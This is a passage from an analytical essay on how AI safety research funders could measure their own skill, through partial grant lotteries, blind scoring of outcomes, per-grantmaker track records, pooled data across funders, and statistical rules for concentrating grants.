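The funder can estimate x by awarding a few of its grants at random. Suppose that in its next round it again has 60 good applications and money for 30. It draws 6 of the 60 at random and funds them whatever their score, then funds the 24 highest-scoring of the rest. On average, 3 of the 6 will come from the lower-scoring half, which the funder would otherwise have rejected.

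The success rate of those three, pooled over many rounds, estimates x. Comparing them with the lower-half projects that the draw missed gives the effect of the money. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) makes this comparison his main argument for lotteries, because earlier attempts to measure how funding affects a researcher's career could not fully separate its effect from those of the researcher's age, institution and other advantages.

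The funder loses few successes to the draw if it has little skill. If x is 40%, replacing three upper-half projects with three lower-half ones loses 3 × 5% = 0.15 successes a round, or about one every seven rounds. If x is only 15%, the draw loses 0.9 successes a round, but the funder can also detect its skill much sooner, since 33 projects in each group are enough to detect a gap of 30 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,500 in each group. A small lottery can therefore reveal great skill or rule it out, but it can't measure a slight advantage. A hits-based funder also risks displacing the project that would have been its only big success.

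Could the funder avoid the lottery by checking whether its highest-scoring grants did better than its lowest-scoring ones? That test has the same weakness as judging Open Philanthropy by its forecasts about grants it had already approved. Suppose scores and results have a correlation of 0.4 across all applications, and the funder backs the top tenth, whose scores are all similar. If s is the spread of scores among funded projects as a share of the spread among all applications, the correlation r falls to

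r × s / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

If scores follow a bell curve and a funder funds only the top-scoring tenth of applications, the standard deviation of the funded projects' scores is 0.41 times that of all scores. A correlation of 0.4 between scores and outcomes across all applications then falls to 0.18 among funded projects. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 takes about 250 funded projects, but detecting one of 0.4 takes only 47 projects drawn at random from all applications. Each random grant therefore provides as much information about the funder's skill as about five ordinary grants.

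*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, where reviewers' rankings were barely related to which grants produced a highly cited paper. Given one grant that did and one that did not, reviewers had ranked the successful one higher 52% of the time. Wang cites Lindner and Nakamura's argument that no study of funded grants alone can properly test whether reviewers have foresight. Funded grants cover a narrow range of scores, funders often renegotiate a project after review, and the low-scoring projects they fund are exceptions that somebody had a reason to make.

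A lottery can give applications different chances of funding. The usual design funds every application above a middle band, rejects every one below it, and gives those within it equal chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that under existing designs, changing one review by a single point can change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. It proposes chances that rise steadily with the score. A funder that records those chances can correct for them afterwards by counting a project funded at a 20% chance five times and one funded at an 80% chance 1.25 times. Fewer weak projects win than if every application had the same chance, but a few heavily weighted results can dominate the estimate.

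Any draw should exclude projects that could do harm, such as ones that might help people misuse AI. The funder also has to treat the winners of the draw like its other grantees. If it gives its favourites extra advice and introductions, they will do better for reasons unrelated to its scores.

### What research funders have found

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, ran almost exactly this test. From 2017, its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas combined a jury with a lottery. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round and the jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every application the jury considered fundable into a drum, including those already chosen, and drew the same number at random. In both groups, 60% of the projects produced publications, and the groups did not differ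 in patent applications either. DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment, adds in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that the effects on later funding and careers were also very similar.

The foundation concluded that the lottery had not reduced quality. The result is also weak evidence that the jury could not tell the best fundable proposals from the rest. The programme made 183 grants from 2013 onwards, some of them before the lottery began. Even if all 183 had been split evenly between jury and lottery, the gap in publication rates would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The lottery drum also included the jury's choices, which made the two groups more alike. And publication is an easy target for a programme that wanted breakthroughs.

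Other lotteries have been smaller or are too recent to judge. The Health Research Council of New Zealand awarded only three to eleven grants a year by lottery, according to the Volkswagen Foundation, and Barnett, who was following the applicants, thought it might take at least a decade to see meaningful differences. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels at the Swiss National Science Foundation used a draw for only 8 of 134 applications. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) explains that three years were not enough to judge research funded by two-year grants, so the trial will continue to 2028. Applications to the Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. A funder that introduces a lottery may therefore attract different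 applicants, which makes it risky to compare success rates before and after the change.

Wang studied rejected work without a lottery. He took 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which were published elsewhere, and asked which ones the conference should have added if it had room for more. The reviewers' scores predicted citations even among these rejected papers. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing them by average score would have given papers that ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw. With room for only 1% more, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

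Wang mainly examined the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer fund a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. After he adjusted for average score, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random draw. This should worry a safety funder that relies on lone enthusiasts, but reviewers might use a real ticket more wisely than their scores suggest. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the papers, and he measured average citations, although golden tickets are meant to find rare, exceptional work. He also studied finished papers, which are easier to judge than proposals.

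Critics reasonably object that lotteries can be unfair to strong applicants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when a funder draws from all proposals above a threshold, a clearly worse proposal can beat a better one. Funders also worry about how a lottery looks. An employee of an Australian agency told Barnett and his colleagues, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing." At the Volkswagen Foundation, winners reported little stigma, but one of the programme's evaluators credited this to the foundation's high reputation and doubted that a less well-known funder would get the same result. A small safety fund could keep private which grants it chose by lottery, provided it told applicants beforehand that it might use one.

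### Scoring the results

A lottery is useful only if somebody scores the projects fairly afterwards. Open Philanthropy's grant investigators usually scored their own predictions, which Prieto says tended to be too detailed for other people to score. Outside scorers have less reason to be generous. They should see funded and rejected projects mixed together, without the original scores.

Outsiders know less, though, and their mistakes make a real difference between two groups of projects harder to detect. Suppose a scorer misjudges 15% of projects, whether they succeeded or failed. True success rates of 45% and 30% will then look like 46.5% and 36%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and the number of projects needed in each group to detect it rises from 160 to about 340. Having two people score some of the projects separately would show how often they disagree. If each project takes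 three hours to score, scoring 60 projects and having a second person score 20 of them takes 240 hours. At $100 an hour that is $24,000, or 0.8% of the budget of a funder that makes 30 grants of $100,000.

The funder should write down what would count as success for each application before it decides which to fund. Otherwise it will have criteria for its grants but not for the rejected projects it wants to compare them with. Stafford and colleagues consider fixing the outcome in advance as important to a trial as the random draw. But research often changes direction for good reasons. Sempere asked whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. That is sensible but relies heavily on the scorer's judgment. A stricter version would allow each project's criterion to be replaced once, by a fixed date, with the approval of someone who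 has not seen any results. The funder would still keep the original criterion on file.

Grantees may aim at whatever the funder scores. If publications count as success, a researcher can divide one result into three papers, and if benchmark scores count, a team can raise its score without making AI systems safer. Grantmakers are similarly tempted to choose projects that are easy to complete. The funder could promise to use the scores only to judge itself, not to decide renewals. Grantees would then have less reason to game the scores or hide failures, but the funder would be ignoring useful information about whom to fund again.

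Publishing the scores causes other problems. Sempere kept his grant-by-grant reviews private partly because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken sensible risks. He also expected some people to find the reviews unfair, stressful or intrusive, and worried that others would treat a researcher worse after a bad review and that a mistaken one could do disproportionate harm. He did show the reviews to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found the reviews useful. At least one grantee publicly offered to let him publish.

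A funder could follow this example by keeping individual scores private and publishing the totals, including how many projects nobody could score. Outsiders couldn't check the totals themselves, so an auditor should be able to check a random sample. The application form could also ask for permission to publish. When Sempere's review came out, the executive director of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any outside review that got enough votes from forum readers. Payment would not depend on the review's conclusions, to avoid tempting reviewers to say what the fund wanted to hear.

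### Whose record is it?

A fund's overall hit rate can hide large differences between its staff, and it becomes much less informative when they leave. Open Philanthropy's system showed each grant investigator and each team how their stated probabilities compared with what happened, with error bars. Prieto found that calibration varied a lot between people, so a general warning about overconfidence would have been bad advice for some of them.

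Scoring each grantmaker separately makes each record very short. If five equally good grantmakers make six of the 30 grants each, and every grant has a 45% chance of success, the best of the five will on average have nearly three more successes than the worst. A manager who does not know this will probably promote the best and retrain the worst. Managers should instead shrink each grantmaker's success rate heavily towards the team's average. The funder should also assign applications to grantmakers at random where it can, since someone who handles only established laboratories will have a higher success rate than a colleague who handles newcomers.

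Pooling data between funders gives more results but less detail about any one person. Stafford and colleagues calculated how large and long a trial would need to be to compare allocating grants by lottery with using ordinary panels at a British health research programme. To detect a moderate difference in patient benefit with 90% power, the trial would need 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications. With 180 suitable applications a year, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final outcomes would arrive about 17 years after the start. They therefore recommend that funders collaborate and choose outcomes they can measure early.

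Safety funders could collect data faster by working together. Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made an estimated 549 grants between them in 2025. If they had chosen a tenth of these by lottery, they would have had 55 random grants in one year, more than the 47 needed to detect a correlation of 0.4 between scores and results. A funder that makes 30 grants a year and chooses three by lottery would need almost 16 years to reach 47. A tenth is a plausible share. According to The Scientist's *Q&A*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, chose to test a partial lottery in programmes that make up about 10% of its research project funding.

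Some funders see better applications than others, a problem that no funder can solve alone but that pooling would also help with. Many safety researchers apply to several funders, so two funders could compare how well their scores predicted the results of the same projects. But they would have to share confidential opinions about applicants in a small field and agree on what success means. Merle Jacob, who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, agreed that a proper experiment needs several funders but noted that such collaborations are rare and often complicated by differences in legal authority.

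### Judging the reasoning without the result

While they wait for results, funders can check how well they reasoned. Before each decision, the grantmaker writes down the main reasons for it, the strongest doubt, the chance of success and what a success would be worth. Reviewers later grade these notes, mixed with notes on rejected applications, without knowing how the projects turned out. Hiding the results guards against the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

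Notes like these let a funder learn more from each project than whether it succeeded. Habryka, for example, backed Alex Turner despite doubting his idea, so a failure caused by careless work would have counted against Habryka's judgment much more than a failure of the idea.

Reviewers who grade the reasoning behind grants may reward good writing, or reasoning that matches their own, including mistaken assumptions the whole field shares. The funder should check from time to time whether the grants with the best-graded reasoning succeed more often. If they don't after a few hundred grants, the grades are probably measuring style. Writing notes also takes time that a grantmaker could spend on another application, so a busy funder might write them only for its largest grants and a random sample of the others.

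### What to do while the record is short

A funder that starts keeping these records today will have to make hundreds of decisions before it can learn much from the records. Spreading money across different agendas protects it from a mistake shared by all its grants and raises the effective sample size of its record. But it also means funding the fifth- or sixth-best agenda, and small grants may leave every team with too few staff to succeed.

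People with strong records are probably better on average, which is a reason to concentrate funding on them. A large grant to a proven team also saves the funder the work of assessing ten small grants. Strong researchers also need freedom to fail. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a study of a Howard Hughes Medical Institute scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. The institute backs selected scientists for years and lets them choose their projects.

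How far to concentrate depends on the record and on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose a grant of m dollars produces value in proportion to p × mᵃ, where p is the grantee's estimated hit rate and a is between 0 and 1. A funder gets the most from its budget when the last dollar adds the same value everywhere, which happens when

grant size is proportional to p^(1/(1 − a))

In the earlier shrinkage example, researchers' hit rates averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. One success in one bet raises the estimate to 33%, three in five to 36%, and twelve in twenty to 45%. Compared with someone who has no record, those people should get:

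| Effect of doubling a grant (illustrative) | One success in one bet | Three in five | Twelve in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% more value (a = 0.25) | 1.2 times as much | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 41% more value (a = 0.5) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 74% more value (a = 0.8) | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |

People who want to concentrate funding and people who want to spread it may therefore disagree mainly about a. A team that needs a large computing budget to do anything useful belongs in the bottom row, and a researcher who needs only a salary belongs in the top one. Concentrating also makes more sense if skill varies more than in this table. With a standard deviation of 20 points, three successes in five would justify about 9 times as much money in the bottom row. But one success never justifies doubling a grant in this table, so a funder that wants to double one after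 a single success needs other evidence, such as its own reading of the work.

The model leaves out the value of learning about newcomers. A grant to someone with no track record produces evidence of that person's ability as well as research, and a funder that only backs its past winners will never find out whether it has overlooked anyone better. It could reserve a fixed share of its budget for newcomers and choose some of them by lottery.

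A funder should decide in advance when it will review an agenda or a grantmaker. If it checks after every result and acts as soon as the numbers look significant, it will often act on luck. With a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, five checks at equal intervals raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. A fixed review point, such as after 30 results or three years, also keeps the funder from cancelling an unpopular project after one bad month. But it means money keeps going to some projects that are plainly failing, so the funder should state beforehand what would justify stopping early, such as fraud, a safety risk or the team's own conclusion that the idea doesn't work.
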